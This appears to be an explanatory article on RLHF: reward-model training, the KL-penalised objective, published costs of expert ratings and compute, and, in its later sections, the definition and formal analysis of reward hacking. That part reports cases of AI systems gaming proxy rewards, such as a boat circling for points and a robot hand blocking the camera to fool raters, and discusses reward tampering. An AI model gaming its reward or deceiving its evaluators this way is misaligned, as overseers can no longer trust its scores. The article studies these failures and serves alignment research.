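# The cost and reward-hacking problems of RLHF with a separate reward model trained on expert ratings

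## How a reward model is trained on ratings and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Raters say which of a model's outputs are better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those ratings to give any output a numerical score, and further training then raises the language model's scores. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to narrow text tasks such as summarisation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to general requests. They turned GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT in three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by the statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun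 (2026), still treats those three stages as the standard pipeline.

### One prompt through three stages

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper shows the screen raters used. The prompt on it is an instruction to summarise a news article, and the outputs are all about parrots. A model that has only learned to continue text may well continue such an instruction instead of following it.

In supervised fine-tuning, raters write good responses to prompts by hand, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the raters. The resulting model can produce a passable summary. It also serves as the reference policy for later training. "Policy" is the usual term for a model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

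Imitation has limits because good demonstrations take a long time to write, and qualities like tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to copy. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. So in the next stage, reward modelling, the fine-tuned model writes several summaries of an article and a rater judges them. For InstructGPT, the rater first scored each summary from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked the summaries from best to worst, with ties allowed.

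The reward model trains on that ordering. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. About 33,000 training prompts therefore gave between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped. These figures slightly overstate how much data there was, because comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into a single pool, the reward model overfit in one pass, meaning it fit quirks of the training data and became less accurate on new data. Keeping all the comparisons from each prompt in the same update prevented this.

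The reward model is a language model whose last layer, which gave probabilities for the next word, has been replaced with one that gives a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter version was less stable in training and would have needed much more compute in the next stage.

In that last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy receives the parrot article and writes a summary, which the reward model scores without any human rating. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Each episode consists of one prompt, one output and one score, and each InstructGPT policy went through 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts. Performance on some public language benchmarks fell during this training, but the team largely reversed the drop by mixing pretraining text into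 the updates.

Raters preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

### Scores, comparisons and the people who give them

A rating can be a score or a comparison between outputs. The InstructGPT raters gave both, but only the comparisons trained the reward model. The reasons go back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's judgements of video clips one to two seconds long. People gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In another test, a program that knew the true reward replaced the people and supplied either comparisons or exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks,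 probably because rewards varied so widely in scale that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither was reliably better.

Comparisons are still the common choice, but they discard a lot of information. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes rating screens that ask how much better one output is on a five- or eight-point scale, and notes that developers still reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training. It also notes that the winning output is often not correct in any absolute sense. One of the two parrot summaries would win even if both misreported the article.

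InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues screened them on how well they spotted sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they wrote responses to delicate prompts. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree and none had a doctorate. Two raters judging the same comparison agreed about 73% of the time.

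That screening did not test professional knowledge, which raters hardly need for summaries of news articles. They do need it when the output is a proof or a long program, because a layperson can say which of two answers looks more convincing but often not which is right. Developers then need expert raters, who have professional knowledge of the subject and are scarcer. According to Lambert, buyers have to book data collection in mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead.

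### From comparisons to scores

Getting scores out of choices takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two outputs A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

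Training then looks for the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable. Each comparison contributes the loss

−log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)),

and training lowers its average. Say the reward model currently puts the speech summary one point above the counting summary. If the rater chose the speech summary, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the counting summary, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the counting summary's score and lowers the other's. Widening a gap that already points the right way keeps helping, but less and less: at a gap of 2 the loss is down to 0.13.

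These formulas use only differences in score, so the reward model learns only differences. Adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions. Because raters compare outputs to the same prompt, the added constant could even vary between prompts without affecting any comparison. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that an output is correct. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0.

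The Bradley-Terry model also implies that raters almost never choose wrongly when one output is much better than the other. In practice, people make such mistakes at a fairly steady rate, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that one choice in ten is random. In a separate test, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, but the models still mispredicted more than a quarter of choices, on the kind of outputs they had trained on.

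### What the reinforcement learning maximises

If the policy simply chased the score, it could drift far from anything the raters had seen and end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y an output that the policy π writes in response, π_ref the reference policy, and λ a positive number that the developers choose. (Ouyang and colleagues write β for λ; Liu and colleagues write τ.) KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved:

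KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], averaged over outputs y from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy's outputs are typically ten times as probable as they were under the reference policy, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. The measure is asymmetric because it averages over the new policy's outputs. A policy that drops half of its old outputs and produces the remaining half twice as often has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, whereas one that regularly produces outputs the reference policy would almost never have produced has a large divergence.

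This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is short. Some rearranging turns the objective into λ log Z(x) minus λ times the divergence between π and π_opt. The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π_opt itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as the evidence. Two things can be read straight off it. An output that the reference policy could never produce stays impossible however well it would score, and a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, which is why it does no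 harm that the comparisons leave that constant open.

A small λ makes the optimal policy very sensitive to differences in score. At the optimum with λ = 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's odds against a rival by 2.7. InstructGPT used λ = 0.02. At that setting, an advantage of a tenth of a point multiplies the odds by about 148, although under Bradley-Terry a rater would pick the higher-scored output only 52.5% of the time. Differences in score that are barely distinguishable from noise would therefore carry great weight. A real run may stop far from the optimum, so how far a policy moves depends on the length of training as well as on λ.

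There is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it involves no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling the reference policy writes n outputs to a prompt and the user of the method keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like it for experiments because n is a clean dial for the amount of optimisation, and because a standard formula converts n into a divergence:

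KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 0.6 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The growth is logarithmic, so drift stays modest even with many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have used as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. That is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of free text, but not for one-word answers.

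### Why have a separate reward model at all?

Raters could in principle score every output during reinforcement learning, which would make a separate reward model unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues rejected this as "prohibitively expensive" because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did, and the researchers estimated that this reduced the feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500. At three to five seconds per answer, each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The raters were not experts, and for most tasks they worked from a description one or two sentences long.

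For language models, a reward model saves a smaller share of the rating work. InstructGPT's raters ranked at least 130,000 outputs to train the reward model, the same order of magnitude as the 256,000 episodes in a single reinforcement learning run. But the same reward model was reused to train policies of three sizes, scoring at least 768,000 episodes in total. It also scored outputs immediately, whereas raters would have had to judge a new batch of 512 outputs before each of the 500 rounds of updates in a run.

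In one variant of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The learned reward had captured only part of the real one. Their remedy was to keep collecting comparisons of the player's current behaviour throughout training, which meant more ratings. InstructGPT did this only in part. Most of its comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models, and only some were of outputs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

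Critics of the design argue that it is too expensive and prone to reward hacking. Developers must pay people, and for difficult subjects experts, to rate outputs, then train another large network on the ratings and run it. Reward hacking arises because the reward model's score is only a proxy for the quality developers want, and a policy optimised strongly enough for that score will produce outputs that score well without being good.

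## Published accounts of what ratings and reward models cost

The bill for a set of ratings is mostly multiplication. A developer who wants N usable comparisons pays roughly

cost = (N / k) × m × (t / 60) × w + management,

where k is the share of ratings that survive quality checks, m is the number of raters per item, t is the minutes one judgement takes and w is the hourly wage. The computing needed to train and run the reward model comes on top.

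Collecting 50,000 comparisons at five minutes each, with one rater per item and nothing discarded, takes about 4,170 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. That costs $83,000 at $20 an hour or $417,000 at $100. Using three raters per item triples the cost to $250,000 or $1.25 million, and if a fifth of the ratings are unusable, it rises to about $313,000 or $1.56 million. Modest changes in several of these assumptions at once can move the total by a factor of ten or more. Published records differ by more than that, mainly because the time per comparison and the hourly wage vary.

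### How long a judgement takes

Judging text takes longer than the few seconds that Christiano and colleagues' raters spent on a pair of video clips. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk $18 an hour to judge answers of about 50 words. Four workers judged each item, producing 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 scores for about $1,000, or 17 cents a judgement. At that wage, $1,000 pays for about 55 hours of work, so each judgement took about half a minute.

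These cheap judgements were noisy. One worker's choices agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half credit where only one side had called a tie. Such noise is the usual reason for paying several raters per item. Even at 17 cents, the team considered human judgements too expensive to collect in the numbers that training needs, so it trained its reward models on about 71,000 judgements from a language model.

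Other prices for ordinary raters are similar. The raters in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), who produced 31,250 scores and comparisons of open-ended answers, earned an average of $15 an hour. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites an earlier team that paid 67 cents per comparison through Google Cloud's annotation service. It also notes that the companies behind leading models usually don't disclose what they pay, so nearly all public figures come from academic projects and smaller companies.

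Raters take considerably longer to compare long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. The five minutes in the worked example therefore seems reasonable, or even a little low, for present-day outputs. When raters also marked individual passages, the whole task took only 455 seconds and yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Raters evidently spend most of their time reading, and developers can get more data from each reading, as Ouyang and colleagues did by having raters rank up to nine outputs at once. But the extra pairs from marking passages all come from the same two answers, so they probably provide less information than ten separate comparisons would.

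*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger effort, in which more than 50 raters worked for two months on 30,000 questions about images and videos, and eight research experts checked their work. This produced 120,000 comparisons. Raters scored each output for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked the outputs and wrote down their reasons. If every output was poor, they wrote a correct answer themselves. If all were equally good, they made a bad one by inserting errors. Image questions with long answers took over eight minutes each, and raters had to redo low-quality items.

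At eight minutes each, the 30,000 questions would take 4,000 hours. Fifty people working full time for two months would supply about 16,000 hours. The raters may well have worked part time, but the gap suggests how much time a project like this could spend on training, checking and repeated work, which a figure for minutes per item doesn't include.

### What physicians, lawyers and programmers charge

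Expert ratings usually take longer and require a higher hourly wage than non-expert ratings. The physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) needed about 30 minutes for each pair of answers, because they also checked the answers against detailed criteria. If two physicians disagreed about which answer was better, a third, more senior one decided. The project paid $4 per pair, or about $8 an hour, and called the per-pair rate competitive.

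*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of its costs. The team had 111 physicians work through 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, GPT-5.1 drafted a list of criteria that fitted the majority's choice, and two more reviews by physicians followed, with further rounds if the reviewers disagreed. The team reports 632.2 hours of work at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is 5.4 minutes per pair. Each pair needed between five and six separate judgments or reviews on average, so each took about a minute, which suggests that either the physicians worked very quickly or the recorded hours are incomplete.

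Both of those projects worked largely outside the American labour market, and US wages are very different. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid US physicians $200 an hour for triage judgements and physicians elsewhere $125. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) paid physicians in Japan about 860,000 yen for some 80 planned hours, or roughly $70 an hour at 150 yen to the dollar, although they were writing and reviewing test cases. At $200 an hour, the half-hour judgement that cost *ProMedical* $4 would cost $100, and 50,000 of them would cost $5 million.

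Lyu and colleagues had three physicians judge pairs that ordinary users had already judged. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. They agreed with the users 60 to 64% of the time. Medical training therefore does change the ratings, and a developer can't simply save money by substituting lay raters. But the physicians also often disagreed with each other, so even expert ratings need several raters per item.

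Pay for legal work varies similarly. Korean legal experts received about $75 for revising and evaluating 80 items in *KoBLEX* (2025), or about $30 an hour for an estimated two and a half hours' work. *DLawBench* (2026) lists $25 to $40 an hour for building a collection of legal consultations and $40 to $60 an hour for experts who validated automated judges.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) is the closest match to expert rating for a reward model. In it, 51 lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores, with a recommended limit of 20 minutes for each. Some of them worked at two large US law firms and contributed their time through the firms' pro bono programmes. The project valued that time at $1,000 an hour and the other lawyers' time at $125, for a total of $48,500, or almost $16 a judgement. Nobody paid the full amount, but it is a fair estimate of the work's value.

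Figures for programmers are less complete. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three professionals checked 946 results from coding agents, comparing each agent's changes with the original bug report, a reference solution and the execution logs. Each result took about an hour. The paper's only statement about pay is that it complied with local labour law, but at $100 an hour the checking would have cost nearly $95,000. Small pieces of code are much easier to judge. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 people with a software background compared short snippets that differed in matters such as how many comments they contained, and many of them compared about 176 pairs each.

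For each record that gives both a cost and a count, the table shows the price per item and what 50,000 items would cost at that price.

| Source of the figure | Work | Cost per item | Cost of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | One crowd worker's judgement of short answers | $0.17 | $8,300 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, citing earlier work | One comparison from an annotation service | $0.67 | $33,500 |
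| Lyu and colleagues | Three physicians' choices on a pair, plus reviewed criteria | $2.16 | $108,000 |
| *ProMedical* | One pair checked in detail by a physician | $4.00 | $200,000 |
| *JudgmentBench* | One lawyer's comparison or score, at estimated value | $15.80 | $790,000 |

The highest price is more than 90 times the lowest. Expert ratings are therefore expensive when American professionals judge long documents, but much less so when physicians work for $8 or $24 an hour. A developer has some choice about where to hire, but raters need to know the law, medical practice and language that the outputs are about.

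### Buying ratings by contract

Large developers mostly buy ratings from data companies, which recruit the raters and add their own margin, so the price is higher than the raters' wages. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and puts a smaller one at about $500,000. That amount would buy around 750,000 comparisons at 67 cents each, or fewer than 32,000 at the value *JudgmentBench* put on its lawyers' time.

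Buyers spend some of the money learning how to collect the ratings. The buyer and vendor correct the instructions during the first weeks, and the buyer discards a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. The goal is for the ratings to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, so the buyer needs its training code and evaluations ready before the first delivery. Ratings that sit unused become outdated. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never gets used in a final model.

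He also reports that vendors put large and prestigious customers first, and that some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. He adds that standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. This may be one reason why, by his account, no open model yet has both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it.

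*Futures of the data foundry business model*, an earlier essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a six-week contract under which Hugging Face, which hosts open models, bought comparisons of its own models' outputs. It was the team's first attempt at using human preferences, and the ratings brought no meaningful gain on its evaluations. In the last weeks, the team had little confidence in the models it was collecting ratings for, but had to continue because the contract was still running. The essay puts big developers' data bills at $10 million or more, and says human data may be cheap compared with what they spend on the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training.

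### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in their blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compare the total estimated 2024 revenues of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the total computing costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenues are about 3.1 times the computing costs.

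The comparison is a useful first attempt, but it does not show that ratings for reward models cost more than computing. The revenue figure covers everything these companies sold. According to Interconnects, developers buy written instructions and evaluations as well as preferences. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay that puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year, describes experts writing example answers, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. Nobody has published the share that goes on ratings. The revenue also includes sales to customers other than the developers of the models on the list. However, it leaves out raters whom developers employ directly, as Google has begun to do, so it also misses some spending on ratings.

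The computing figure also covers only the final training runs, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. Leaving out the earlier research matters a great deal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs of released models. The final-run share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

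If final runs make up a tenth of research computing across the industry, human data that costs 3.1 times as much as final runs costs about 0.3 times as much as all research computing. With MiniMax's share, the ratio is 0.7. Human data is the smaller expense in both cases, though three companies are a small sample and Denain and Wu's estimates have wide error bars. A more direct comparison supports this finding. Scale AI's entire revenue in 2024, about $870 million, was less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

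Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold increase largely to Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and don't expect such growth to last. But another $99 million can't account for an 88-fold rise in a total that includes Scale AI's $870 million. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates than the industry's growth rate.

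Their two case studies assume that each training example costs $100. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning, so at that price the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing, so its data would have cost 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang correctly argue that the data would still cost more than the computing at a tenth of that price. But $100 is a plausible price for having an expert write a hard problem with a checkable answer, which this kind of training needs. A comparison is usually much cheaper, and whether comparisons cost more than computing depends on who the raters are. At 67 cents each, 140,000 comparisons would cost $94,000, about a fifth of what MiniMax-M1's computing cost. At the *JudgmentBench* value,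 they would cost $2.2 million, more than four times as much as the computing.

### What the reward model adds in computing and memory

Training the reward model takes little compute. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). By that rule, training InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model on one pass through its ranked outputs, of which there were at most about 300,000, would take about 0.13 petaflop/s-days if a prompt and output together ran to 1,000 tokens. (One petaflop/s-day is what a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day.) Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT policy took 60 petaflop/s-days, including the pretraining text they mixed in, and that GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640. The reinforcement learning stage added less than 2% to the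 pretraining compute.

The reinforcement learning stage appears to cost less than the ratings. Denain and Wu assume that a GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. If reinforcement learning uses 10% of a current GPU's peak speed, which is within the range they consider, the stage's 60 petaflop/s-days would cost $22,000 to $44,000 today. Ranking the outputs for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost $165,000, assuming 15 minutes per prompt and $20 an hour. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of computing, because developers make many trial runs and can reuse the same ratings in all of them. Reinforcement learning has also grown since 2022, so the 2% figure may not hold for current models.

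Memory is where the extra networks are most noticeable. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, works with four of them: the policy, a frozen copy of the reference policy for the drift penalty, the reward model, and a value network that learns to predict what score an output will get, which makes the updates less erratic. In a common setup a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records, while a frozen one needs 2. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, their requirements are:

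| Network | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | in training | 112 GB |
| Value network | in training | 112 GB |
| Reference policy | frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 14 GB |

The total is 252 GB, against 112 GB for supervised fine-tuning of the same policy, before counting the memory for generating text and for intermediate results. A team with barely enough memory for fine-tuning therefore cannot run PPO on the same model. But the reward model accounts for only a tenth of the extra 140 GB. Most of the rest is for the value network, which PPO uses but some other algorithms do not.

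Scoring adds a similarly small share of the work. Running a network on a text takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. If all four networks are the same size and each output is used for one update, the reward model's scoring takes about a tenth of the arithmetic in a round. Developers can also make the reward model smaller than the policy. For the largest InstructGPT policy, the reward model and a value network of the same size together needed about 108 GB of memory, compared with more than 3,000 GB for the policy and its reference copy.

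### Ratings that go out of date

A developer may have to pay for ratings and reward model training more than once, because the reward model learns from the outputs of a particular policy and reinforcement learning changes that policy. Comparisons work best when they are on-policy, meaning that raters judge outputs of the current model or a close predecessor. Demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning stay useful longer because, as Lambert explains, they are used directly on a base model and need not come from the model in training.

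Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, in weekly batches. As the ratings accumulated, it trained better reward models and used them to train successive versions of the chat model. Each version wrote somewhat different outputs, and Meta found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on outputs unlike those it had trained on. It therefore gathered fresh comparisons using the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of training. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection.

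By the end, Meta had more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. If each took five minutes, they would take about 118,000 hours in total and cost $2.4 million at $20 an hour, or nearly $12 million at $100 an hour. These figures are illustrative because the five minutes is assumed, but they fit the data bills of $10 million and more that Interconnects mentions. Repeated collection also spreads the cost over the whole project, since a team can't buy all its ratings at the start. It needs raters, a vendor and a working pipeline for as long as it keeps training.

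Developers can avoid much of this cost by using existing reward models and data. Several groups have published reward models that anyone can download, and according to Lambert, many new teams use these or feedback from AI systems and collect no human ratings. Those teams pay only the modest cost of running the model. Meta used public comparison datasets to train its first reward models while it was collecting its own ratings. It saw no harm from the public data and kept it in the training set.

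A free reward model, however, was trained on ratings of other models' outputs. Meta tested two public reward models on its own helpfulness comparisons, and they picked the response that raters preferred 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Meta's own helpfulness model did so 63.2% of the time. The test was not quite fair, because the public models were much smaller as well as trained on different data, and public models from 2023 are a poor guide to current ones. Still, a team that downloads a reward model needs to check whether it works on its own policy's outputs, and the most direct way is to pay people to rate a sample of them.

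## The definition of reward hacking and the proof that most proxies are hackable

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim anyway. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it steered in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet the agent's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

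OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. Six months later, it announced Christiano and colleagues' experiments in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a failure caused by human feedback. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it in the raters' video clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

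The boat's reward was a score that the game's designers wrote by hand, whereas the robot's came from ratings. The robot's reward model may well have predicted the raters' choices accurately, but the raters couldn't see whether the hand was touching the object. More ratings from the same camera angle would probably not have helped.

### Four overlapping terms

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss both cases in *Specification gaming*. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of a bug in the simulator.

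Reward hacking, taken literally, is a narrower term that means optimising a proxy reward in a way that leads to poor results on the true reward, but many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes from machine learning research in *AI Finds A Way*. They separate systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, though they note that the categories overlap. The boat is an example of the first kind, and the sliding robot, which broke a constraint its designers had taken for granted, is an example of the second.

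In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as by altering a sensor or the computer memory that stores the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, so that their wishes become easier to satisfy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects show up in the state of the environment. The robot hand is close to that boundary because it did not alter the camera but controlled what the camera showed.

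Goodhart's law, the most general of the four terms, is the observation that optimising a proxy measure tends to have perverse results. The name comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law applies to institutions as well as machines. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

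### A definition that depends only on rankings

The problems with the boat and the robot were noticed only after training. Skalse and colleagues asked whether one can determine in advance, given only a proxy reward and a true reward, if any change in policy could increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

Let J(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. For a language model that writes one output per prompt, this is simply the average reward of its outputs. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with values J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to a given environment and set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

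J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π′ is better than π under one reward function and worse under the other. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable. A pair does not count if the two policies have the same value under the proxy but different values under the true reward.

A pair of reward functions can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. One function may be trivial, giving every policy in the set the same value, so there is nothing to optimise. Or the two may be equivalent, ranking all the policies in the same order. A designer would like something in between, because a proxy is usually a cruder version of the true reward.

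Skalse and colleagues call such a cruder version a simplification. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if three conditions hold for the policies in the set:

- whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′);
- whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), J₂(π) = J₂(π′);
- at least one pair of policies has different values under R₁ and equal values under R₂.

A simplification can therefore erase distinctions but can't reverse them or introduce new ones. Every simplification is unhackable with respect to the original, but some unhackable pairs are not simplifications.

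The definition is strict because it includes no assumption about how training moves from one policy to the next. Skalse and colleagues chose it because deep reinforcement learning is hard to predict. A run may get stuck far from the optimum or suddenly discover a quite different behaviour. If the two reward functions are unhackable, no increase in the proxy can reduce the true reward, however training proceeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as canonical and particularly strict.

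### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy, one with no randomness, is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight such policies. A reward function assigns a number to each room, and a policy's value is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans.

Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the proxy leaves out the kitchen, so it is [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable on the set of eight deterministic policies. If one policy beats another on the proxy, it cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. Cleaning the kitchen adds only 1 to the other policy's true reward, so that reward can at most equal the first policy's.

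If the proxy leaves out the bedroom too, it becomes [1, 0, 0], and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

Ignoring differences of degree can likewise be safe or unsafe. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2. The attic and bedroom together then score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3). As a rule of thumb, a proxy can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes.

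The proxy [1, 1, 0] also shows why simplification is the more demanding condition. A simplification cannot add distinctions that the true reward lacks. The proxy looks simpler than [1, 1, 1], but it is not a formal simplification because it assigns different rewards to a clean attic and a clean kitchen, which the owner values equally.

This pair of rewards is unhackable for deterministic policies but becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the kitchen every time and the attic half the time. It scores 0.5 on the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 1.5 on the true reward. Another policy cleans only the attic, every time, and scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Between deterministic policies, any gain on the proxy is at least 1, which is enough to offset the loss of the kitchen. When policies can involve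 chance, the gain can be 0.5 or 0.01, while the kitchen still adds 1 to the true reward.

### Why chance makes almost every proxy hackable

Each of the robot's policies corresponds to a point in a cube, with one axis for the probability of cleaning each room. The eight deterministic policies are the corners, and policies that involve chance fill the rest. Under any one reward function, policies of equal value lie on a plane. For the true reward [1, 1, 1], these planes cut the cube at a slant, while for the proxy [1, 1, 0] they are parallel to the kitchen axis.

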